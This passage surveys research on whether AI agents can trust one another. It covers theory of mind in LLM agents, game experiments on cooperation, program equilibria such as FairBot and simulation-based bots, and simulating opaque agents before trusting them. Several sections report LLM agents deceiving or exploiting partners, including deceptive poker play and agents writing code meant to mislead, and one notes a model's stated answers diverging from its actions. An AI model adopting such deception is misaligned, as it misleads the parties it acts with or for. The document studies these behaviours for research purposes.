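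The calculation works only if the types behave differently in the situations the buyer has seen. If the other half of the market consists of opportunists, who keep every small promise and break the first large one, the buyer's estimate is still about 50% after ten small promises have been kept.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), trained a neural network to do this kind of inference. The network summarised the past behaviour of simulated agents moving around small grids and predicted what each would do next. It also passed a version of the false-belief test. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, note that such networks needed training on examples of behaviour, whereas a buyer's agent often meets a supplier for the first time.

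Another approach accounts for the fact that the partner is learning too. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced a method known as LOLA. Call the first agent's strategy x, the second agent's strategy y, and the first agent's average payoff V₁(x, y). An ordinary learner changes x a little in whatever direction raises V₁, as if y were going to stay put. A LOLA learner works as follows:

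1. It estimates the partner's next learning step, Δy, which is the small change in y that would raise the partner's own payoff V₂(x, y).
2. It changes x in the direction that raises V₁(x, y + Δy), its payoff after the partner has learned.

Since Δy depends on x, the learner also takes into account what its behaviour will teach the partner. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner finds that defecting gives it a higher payoff, and it drifts into defection along with its partner. A LOLA learner can find that copying the partner's previous move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat, teaches the partner to cooperate. Two LOLA learners arrived at this strategy, while two ordinary learners did not.

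A successor, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2025), simplifies the calculation. An agent trained this way becomes more likely to choose actions that benefit both sides when its dealings with the partner have gone well. These methods shape a partner during its training, but a firm's agent usually meets a model that is no longer being trained, and can influence it only through what enters the model's record of the conversation.

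Language models made it possible to write guesses about a partner in ordinary words. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 that handles each partner in four steps:

1. It reads its record of the partner's behaviour and writes down a hypothesis, such as "this player always defects".
2. For each of its best hypotheses so far, it predicts the partner's next move.
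3. It compares the predictions with what the partner does. A right prediction moves that hypothesis's score 30% of the way towards 1, and a wrong one moves it 30% of the way towards −1.
4. Once a score passes 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis until the score falls below 0.7 again.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76). One wrong prediction lowers even a perfect score to 0.4. This scoring suits a game in which opponents change strategy without warning. It would be a poor way to judge a supplier, because one lapse after a thousand kept promises would count as heavily as one after ten.

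### Experiments that switch it on and off

Mu and colleagues gave agents built on Llama-3.3-70B a fixed order of theory of mind and measured how well they worked together. In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds, and both get 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start on the same option, cannot talk, and see only what the other chose in the previous round.

| Orders of the two agents | Choice game (best 75 points) | Passing in a narrow space (limit 30 steps) | Cooking together (limit 100 steps) |
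|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 7–8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7–8 | 49–51 |

In the choice game, an agent of order 0 sees that its partner chose A and switches to B. Two agents of order 0 both switch and collide again. An agent of order 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays. Two agents of order 1 both stay. An agent of order 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches. The pair succeeds only if one switches and the other stays, which happens when their orders are one apart.

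An adaptive agent, which makes a prediction for each of the three orders and follows the one with the best record, scored 70 to 75 points with every fixed partner. Two copies of it scored 0 together when each followed the prediction with the best record, because they kept adjusting in step. They scored 68 when each chose at random among the predictions in proportion to their records. The mismatched pairs did much better, scoring 41 to 66 points, when there were three options instead of two and the model's choices were more random.

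Agents in these tasks share every reward, so they have no temptation to defect. The tasks therefore show when theory of mind helps agents coordinate, but not whether it helps them trust each other. Cross and colleagues come closer to testing trust, with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that agents play by moving around a map and collecting resources. Their agent, which forms hypotheses about its partner, earned the highest reward of any language-model agent, including one that was identical except that it planned without those hypotheses. It did especially well with partners who played tit-for-tat, because it forgave occasional defections and so avoided long cycles of retaliation. With partners who began by defecting, it defected in return until they switched to cooperating.

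Yet an older agent with no language model, trained by trial and error, earned more than any of them. Cross and colleagues think it may have collected resources more efficiently, since the language-model agent wasted many steps walking. They also note that fixed rules such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without inferring anything about the partner.

### More reasoning, less cooperation

Cooperation does not seem to depend mainly on thinking harder about the situation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), models that reasoned more cooperated less. GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game for four players, which doubled all contributions and divided them equally. Each contributed point returned only half a point to the contributor, so a player always earned more by keeping the points. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered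 at once and in 33% when it worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut its contributions by 58%.

They then compared models sold with and without reasoning, with 100 trials in each game. The table shows how often each cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
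| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell sharply in two model families and only slightly in Claude, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by contributing less. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less too, and in groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%.

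This is weaker evidence against theory of mind than it looks. In both games, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner thinks, so a player can reach that answer without modelling anyone. One reasoning chain that Li and Shirado describe starts with the objective, works out the consequences of each option, compares them, and ends with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". It includes no step for working out what the other players believe or will do next. The experiment shows what happens when a model calculates its own payoff more carefully. The Traveler's Dilemma, where a player has to reason about the other's reasoning, would be a better test.

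The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models has also faded. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, and speculate that this is because developers now train all of them on text from earlier reasoning models.

### Whether agents respond to their partners at all

An agent may cooperate out of habit, regardless of its partner. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game in which six players start with 40 units each. Each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a probability that the players know. The group does best by contributing nothing when that probability is below one half, and by reaching exactly 120 when it is above one half,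 for example with 20 units each.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when there was nothing to prevent. Huynh and colleagues then grouped one model with five scripted partners who either never contributed or always contributed 4 units. The group cannot reach the target in the first case and reaches it without the model in the second, so the model's best total contribution is 0 in both. The table shows how much the models contributed, with the amount contributed after the outcome was certain in brackets.

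| Model | Beside partners who give nothing | Beside partners who always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

The models did respond to their partners, despite what the title suggests. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. But their responses were simple. In 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played exactly as a payoff-maximiser would, and in all 186 the best play was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway. The models did not know that their partners were following a script, so some early contributions may have been attempts to find out. That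 cannot explain the units they contributed after the outcome was certain, though some of these may be arithmetic errors, since the prompt did not show the running total.

A group that cooperates out of shared habit can fail when one member has a different habit. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its share. If the five Gemini agents had predicted this, they could have covered the missing 2 units.

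### Theory of mind or a memory of the tests

In separate calls, the researchers also asked the models whether contributing 2 units in every round and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than contributing nothing and missing it. Three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but kept contributing the same amount. A model's answers to questions are therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do, which is relevant to a long dispute about theory of mind in language models.

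Kosinski, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), found that GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Ullman, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), made small changes to such tasks that alter the correct answer. In one, a person looks at a transparent bag labeled "chocolate" and can see that it holds popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that they would believe the label, as they would if the bag were opaque. The training text of these models contains many such stories, so a correct answer to a standard one is weak evidence that a model can infer beliefs. Both studies used models that are now old, and researchers have since designed new tests.

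*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) defines an agent as having functional theory of mind if its behaviour is consistent with keeping and updating models of others' mental states, whether or not it has inner understanding. That is the right standard for a trading partner, who needs accurate predictions but doesn't need to know what produces them. However, the same behaviour can have several explanations. In the choice game, agents of order 0 and order 2 make identical moves. One version of Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent put 36% of its weight on order 2 when it cooked with a partner that had learned by trial and error, with no theory of mind built in.

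Memorised patterns are also unreliable when a partner most depends on them. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that an agent may rely on common patterns of interaction instead of modelling the particular agent it faces, and that its view of a peer may change each time the language model reprocesses its memories. Cross and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 sometimes reached the right hypothesis about an opponent by reasoning alone, but not consistently, and their scoring procedure compensated for this. The most informative test is to change the partner's behaviour and see whether the agent's behaviour changes in response, as Huynh and colleagues did.

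### Reciprocity, and the temptation to exploit

Cooperation doesn't require theory of mind. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, without needing to know what the partner thinks. Dafoe and colleagues attribute its success to four properties. It starts by cooperating, retaliates against defection, forgives, and is easy for others to understand. The partner only needs to understand the strategy well enough to notice that the player cooperates in response to cooperation.

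The case for theory of mind is stronger when an agent can't decide what to do by copying its partner. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between maintaining an arrangement that already works, which agents can do from experience, and moving to a new one, which they first have to imagine. If a port closes halfway through a five-year supply agreement, the buyer's agent has no last move to copy. It has to work out which substitute the supplier could deliver and whether the supplier would regard a request for one as a breach. So an agent can keep a routine promise without theory of mind, but it is likely to need some to keep a long-term promise when something happens that nobody foresaw.

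An agent can also use this ability to take advantage of its partner. Cross and colleagues built an agent that earned about nothing in a version of rock-paper-scissors while it was gathering information, then won consistently once it had identified its opponent's habit. Lin and Hou had language-model agents play poker. Those with a memory of earlier hands learned to predict their opponents, and some also modelled what the opponents thought of them, while those without a memory did neither. The agents with memory also departed from the theoretically optimal strategy, and those that knew poker deceived more precisely.

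Whether accurate prediction leads to cooperation depends on the strategy being predicted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who correctly predicts that its partner will always cooperate earns 3 points a round by defecting, compared with 2 by cooperating. A player who correctly predicts tit-for-tat and expects a long game does better to cooperate, because constant defection earns 3 points once and 1 point a round after that. A predictable agent is therefore safe only if others can also predict that cheating it will leave them worse off.

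## Agents that can read each other's code

A firm can predict a computer program better than it can predict a person, because it can read the program's code before dealing with it. Suppose two firms each write a program to make a decision for them, and each program receives the other's code as input. Each program's move can then depend on how the other would behave. Game theorists call this a program game or an open-source game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, meaning a pair of programs where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own program.

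A program that can read another program's code can make the conditional commitment that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it can base its move on that code, which exists before either program moves.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 with a very short program: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect. (A standard programming technique lets a program reproduce its own text, so that it has something to compare the other text with.)

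Critch (2016) analyzes this program in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If both firms submit the program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each firm gets 2. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the first firm gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Neither firm gains by switching, even though they play only once and no reputation is at stake.

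However, the arrangement is brittle. If one firm adds a comment to its program, or changes a single character without affecting what the program does, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each firm gets 1. The same happens if one firm writes its program in C++ and the other in Python.

Each firm could instead keep a list of acceptable programs, but somebody has to draw up the list beforehand, and a program that isn't on it gets no cooperation, even if it would have behaved well. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted a program that could work out whether another program deserves cooperation.

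### Cooperating on a proof

Their solution, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. A proof here is a formal derivation in a standard system of arithmetic, starting from the other program's text. If that system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it never gets a payoff of 0.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a result in logic known as Löb's theorem. This outcome is less obvious, since each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, and one would expect both searches to fail and both bots to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them got it right at first.

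According to Löb's theorem, for any mathematical statement S, a reliable system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can also prove S. This is surprising because such claims look harmless, and one might expect the system to be able to prove all of them. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If mathematicians could prove "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true", they could also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

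The argument for the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself, and which means "if L is provable, then S is true". It assumes that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", and then goes as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of S.
2. So if L is provable, S is provable.
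3. By assumption, if S is provable, then S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 3 gives S.

Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of S existed, each FairBot could derive from it a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate, which would make S true. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove S. The FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

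Both firms using FairBot is a program equilibrium. If one firm switches to a program that defects, it gets 1 point instead of 2, because the other firm's FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate and so defects too. If it switches to a program that provably cooperates, it still gets 2.

A real computer cannot search through proofs forever. Critch therefore considered a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. If k is too small, two of these programs defect against each other. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that the programs cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers two independently written programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and allows for longer proofs when the other program is longer.

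A FairBot cannot do better by defecting at the last moment, even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Defecting against a cooperating partner would earn 3 points instead of 2, but a program that defected after finding its proof would have a different text, and the other FairBot would have found no proof of its cooperation. Critch concludes that nobody can ever defect against a cooperating FairBot. This removes the usual temptation to break a promise once the partner has cooperated, as long as the firm cannot overrule its own program.

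FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues point out that the program need not be anyone who deserves consideration, so cooperating with it isn't necessarily decent. A person with a cold could be said to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and nobody thinks the person should repay it by infecting others.

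Cooperation is also less secure because FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate. A firm that faces FairBot gets 2 points whether it submits FairBot or a program that always cooperates, so it loses nothing by switching to the simpler program. The other firm can then replace FairBot with a program that always defects and get 3 points.

To deal with this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but a firm that switched to always cooperating would drop from 2 points to 0 against PrudentBot.

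### Cooperating on a simulation

Instead of proving what the other program will do, a program could run it and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each run starts another run, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this endless loop with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

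When two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. At each level, the program cooperates outright with probability ε, which ends the chain. The chance that the chain goes beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average and goes beyond 100 in only 0.6% of cases. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both firms' programs cooperate every time.

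To see whether a firm could do better with another program, it helps to write the payoffs differently. A player gets 1 point, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose a firm submits a program that cooperates with probability p against Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the firm's average payoff is

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

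If ε is below one half, the firm's expected score rises with p, so it does best by always cooperating (p = 1), which gives it 2 points. A firm that always defects (p = 0) gets 1 + 2ε, or 1.10 points when ε is 0.05. If ε is above one half, always defecting gives more than 2 points, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

A smaller ε reduces the gain from defecting but makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.01, a defector gets only 1.02, but the chain has 100 levels on average. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long run times as a weakness of this method.

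The table shows what each program earns against four opponents. The rewritten copy behaves exactly like the program but has a different text.

| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program (ε = 0.05) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 |

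Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. The "last move" it copies is what the other program does one level down in the chain. He shows how to similarly turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

With three or more players, the method may never finish running. With three, for example, each program simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, so the number of simulations tends to grow unless ε is at least one half. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this by having each program first draw a random time step and then simulate the others only at earlier time steps, which limits the number of levels of simulation from the start.

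Proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld (2022) discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose FairBot meets Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. If FairBot provably cooperates, then so does Oesterheld's program. FairBot would find that proof and cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies again and both programs cooperate.

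PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program defects against a constant defector. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so if PrudentBot requires proof of certain defection, it will find none and defect. The two programs would then nearly always defect against each other, even though each cooperates with its own copies. Firms would therefore have to agree on more than the general idea of conditional cooperation.

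### Two meanings of "robust"

Critch and Oesterheld call their programs robust because the programs cooperate with others that are written differently. This kind of robustness doesn't ensure that a commitment will last. A buyer who has read a supplier's program knows how that program will decide today, but not whether the supplier will run the same program next year or whether an attacker could alter it in the meantime. Even today, the program that runs may differ from the text the supplier showed.

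In a five-year supply agreement, both firms will update their software many times. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program would stop cooperating at the first update that only one firm installed, even if the update fixed a spelling mistake. FairBot would keep cooperating after that update, but it would stop if an update made the other program defect. It can therefore maintain a commitment through harmless changes, as long as each firm receives the other's new code after every update.

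### Which outcomes programs can support

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Barasz and colleagues credit one general result of this kind to Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, who published a "folk theorem" for commitments in 2010. Folk theorems show that players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. In the version for program games given in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), programs can sustain any outcome that the players can bring about and that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure 1 point by defecting.

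For example, both firms could submit the same program, which checks whether the two texts are identical. If they are, the first firm defects with probability 0.4 and otherwise cooperates, while the second firm always cooperates. If they differ, the program defects. The first firm gets 2.4 points on average and the second gets 1.2. The second firm gets a poor deal, but it would get at most 1 point with a different program, so it has no reason to switch.

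So reading each other's code can make an agreement binding, but it does not settle which agreement the firms should make. If one firm submits the unequal program above and the other submits Tennenholtz's, the texts differ and both get 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by changing its own program alone. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of bargaining without showing how to resolve it. (Work on safe Pareto improvements looks for commitments that reduce this risk without making any party worse off.)

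Lin and colleagues cite work by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) as showing that outcomes can be counterintuitive or unstable even when every program is fully visible. Löb's theorem can produce such an outcome. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects looks more generous than FairBot, because it cooperates by default. Yet two copies of this program defect against each other, which is a worse result than two FairBots reach. To see why, let S be "both defect". If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other defects, and would defect, so S would be true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and both programs defect.

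There is also no single best program that every firm could adopt. For any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but found no satisfactory definition of the best program, even among those that reason as FairBot does.

### Can language models read strategies?

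Until recently, research on program games was almost entirely theoretical. Language models can now write programs and read those of others, which makes experiments possible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand strategies written as code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They determined the correct answers by running the programs.

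The researchers also tested two altered versions of the code to check that the models were following its logic and not just recognising names such as "TitForTat". One version removed the comments and strategy names, and the other replaced almost every name with a meaningless string. The table shows how often models answered correctly when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names removed | All names scrambled |
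|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were probably analysing the code. Reasoning mattered much more for some of the others. Mistral Small was right only 40.2% of the time on the original code when it had to answer immediately. All the models did worse on the 85 of the 239 programs that make random choices.

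Whether 88% accuracy is enough depends on how much a firm loses from a mistake. Suppose two firms each have a model read the other's program and cooperate if the model predicts that the other will. If the model is wrong 12% of the time, each firm cooperates with probability 0.88 and gets 1.88 points on average. A firm whose program always defects is wrongly predicted to cooperate 12% of the time and gets 1.24 points on average. With these payoffs, cooperating this way scores higher than always defecting as long as the error rate is below one third.

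But the test included no programs written to deceive, so it did not measure how well a model reads hostile code. A partner needs to know that, because a firm would average more than 1.88 if it could write a defecting program that fooled the other firm's model more than 44% of the time.

### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes one, so a cooperative player leaves the other's coins alone.

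The agents' programs played ten rounds, after which each agent could read the other's program and the results and write a new program. The agents did this ten times in each of ten runs. Each agent had one of three instructions: to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the other, or to maximise it and use deception where that helped.

All three kinds of agent generally did best with a partner that had the cooperative instruction. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote programs that defended against what the other player had done before. The deceptive agents tried to exploit the other player most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. A language model (GPT-4o) classified the programs, so these classifications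 are less certain than the payoffs.

The programs used each other's code most in the first of the ten rewrites and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, because the agents found that variants of tit-for-tat worked nearly as well as anything else and were hard to exploit. The agents still responded to their opponents when rewriting their programs (only 9.9% of the later programs showed no such reaction), but the programs relied mostly on what had happened in the game. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can write good strategies for repeated games than that reading code enables cooperation that would otherwise be impossible. A single-round game would test the effect of reading code more directly, because the programs would have no history to use.

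The researchers also calculated how a large population would change if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depends on where the population starts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three kinds of instruction, and a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible alternative program.

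Lin and colleagues tested a more systematic method, in which a language model (o4-mini) reads the other player's program and writes the best reply it can. The new program is run, the errors and payoffs are fed back to the model, and the process repeats for each player in turn. In three games where two players have to choose matching moves, the programs quickly reached the best possible outcome. In the hardest of these games, each player gets 11 points for the best pair of moves and loses 30 for one wrong combination.

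Results were much less stable in a task where two agents must collect food together on a grid. Some runs came close to the best possible score, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later stages. Some of the programs did not run at all. Lin and colleagues kept the programs from the sixteenth step, which had scored highest.

Both players always got the same reward in the matching games, and they needed each other to collect any food in the grid task. Neither player could gain by cheating, so the experiments show that models can coordinate by reading code but provide no evidence that they can trust each other that way.

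In the hardest matching game, each program chooses the same move every time without reading the other program's code, which the model had already read while writing its own. One program contains the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." The comment is cheap talk because it has no effect on what the program does, but the line below it commits the program by fixing its move.

### Why neural networks are different

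All these results assume that a program's text reveals what the program will do. That assumption fails for the neural networks on which AI agents run. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and no one can read a strategy from them as one reads a line of code. Lin and colleagues describe two obstacles to letting one network read another:

- **Size.** A network that takes another's weights as input has to be large enough to process them. If the second network also has to read the first, each must grow to keep up with the other.
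- **Representation.** Rearranging the units inside a network leaves its behaviour unchanged but produces a completely different list of numbers. Two networks can also learn to behave alike and have very different weights.

The three methods fail to different degrees. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that a proof about what a large network will do may be difficult or impossible to find. FairBot would therefore usually defect against such a network. Tennenholtz's program only needs to compare the two agents' code, and two firms could check that their agents use identical weights. But the agents would also need identical instructions, tools and records of past conversations, and firms with opposed interests will seldom give their agents the same instructions.

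Oesterheld's program is the most promising of the three because it only has to run the other agent, not analyze how it works. But each level of the chain would require running a large model again, and the other firm would have to hand over its agent, including the instructions that reveal the highest price it would pay. The method also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in a real decision.

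A firm could avoid these problems by having its language model write a short program that makes the decision, as in both sets of experiments. For a five-year supply agreement, the two firms could put the price formula and the delivery schedule into programs that both can read and test. But if a port closed in the third year and the programs had no rule for it, the language models would have to decide, and neither firm could tell from the weights what the other's model would do.

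## Checking an agent whose workings are opaque

A partner can test an agent by running it, even if they cannot read its strategy from the neural network's weights. Developers can copy a model exactly, and a copy with the same instructions and records should behave much as the original would. A buyer who obtains a copy of a supplier's agent can therefore put it in a situation where cheating would be profitable and see what it does.

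### Paying to run the other agent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) works out when such a test is worth its price. In its example, Alice is considering letting an AI agent from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the agent cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Bobble shares enough of the agent's code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the agent and find out whether it will cooperate. The table shows each side's gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

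| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates, then decides** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble gains by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing. Simulation doesn't remove the temptation completely. If Bobble always sent an honest agent, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by sending a dishonest one. In the equilibrium that helps them both, each side therefore acts partly at random:

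- Bobble sends a defecting agent 7% of the time. Simulating always costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 if the agent would have defected, so at 7% she gains as much by simulating as by trusting blindly.
- Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly the rest of the time. An honest agent always earns Bobble 25, and a dishonest one earns it 150 one time in six, which is also 25 on average.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If the simulation cost more than $20,000, Alice would do better to walk out.

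In a second equilibrium, Bobble defects most of the time and Alice walks out without checking, so being able to simulate Bobble makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that when distrust of the simulated agent is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows an outcome that is better for both sides, provided it takes few enough resources.

In other games, the ability to simulate the other player does harm. Suppose two people start a business together, and the second locks the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The first could steal the money by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison. If the first could learn the password by simulating the second, the second would never agree to the business, and both would lose their share of the profits.

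Simulation can even hurt the side that does it, although it is free and voluntary. A supplier who knows that the buyer will simulate its agent can send one that refuses any price below a high minimum. The buyer then sees that haggling is useless, like the seller facing Schelling's house buyer.

### When the agent acts at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running a copy of an agent once shows only one thing the agent might do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) studied a player whose simulation of an agent reveals how likely it is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time. Suppose Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, it steals the loan. Lending is profitable for Alice on average if the robot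 cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or 83.3%.

Bob knows this too, so he has no reason to send a fully honest robot. He can send one that cooperates just over 83.3% of the time, and Alice will still trust it after simulating it, because she has already paid for the simulation. But trusting such a robot earns her almost nothing, so she can't recover that cost. She therefore doesn't simulate, and since she has no other reason to trust Bob, she walks out.

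Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially without it noticing, for example by keeping the money at a more secure bank in a place with higher taxes. Partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and lets it steal only $25,000 if it defects. Alice now does better with full trust than with partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or 88.2%. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep the rate that high. If a simulation costs $2,000, then 8% of the time he still sends a robot that always defects, but on average Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

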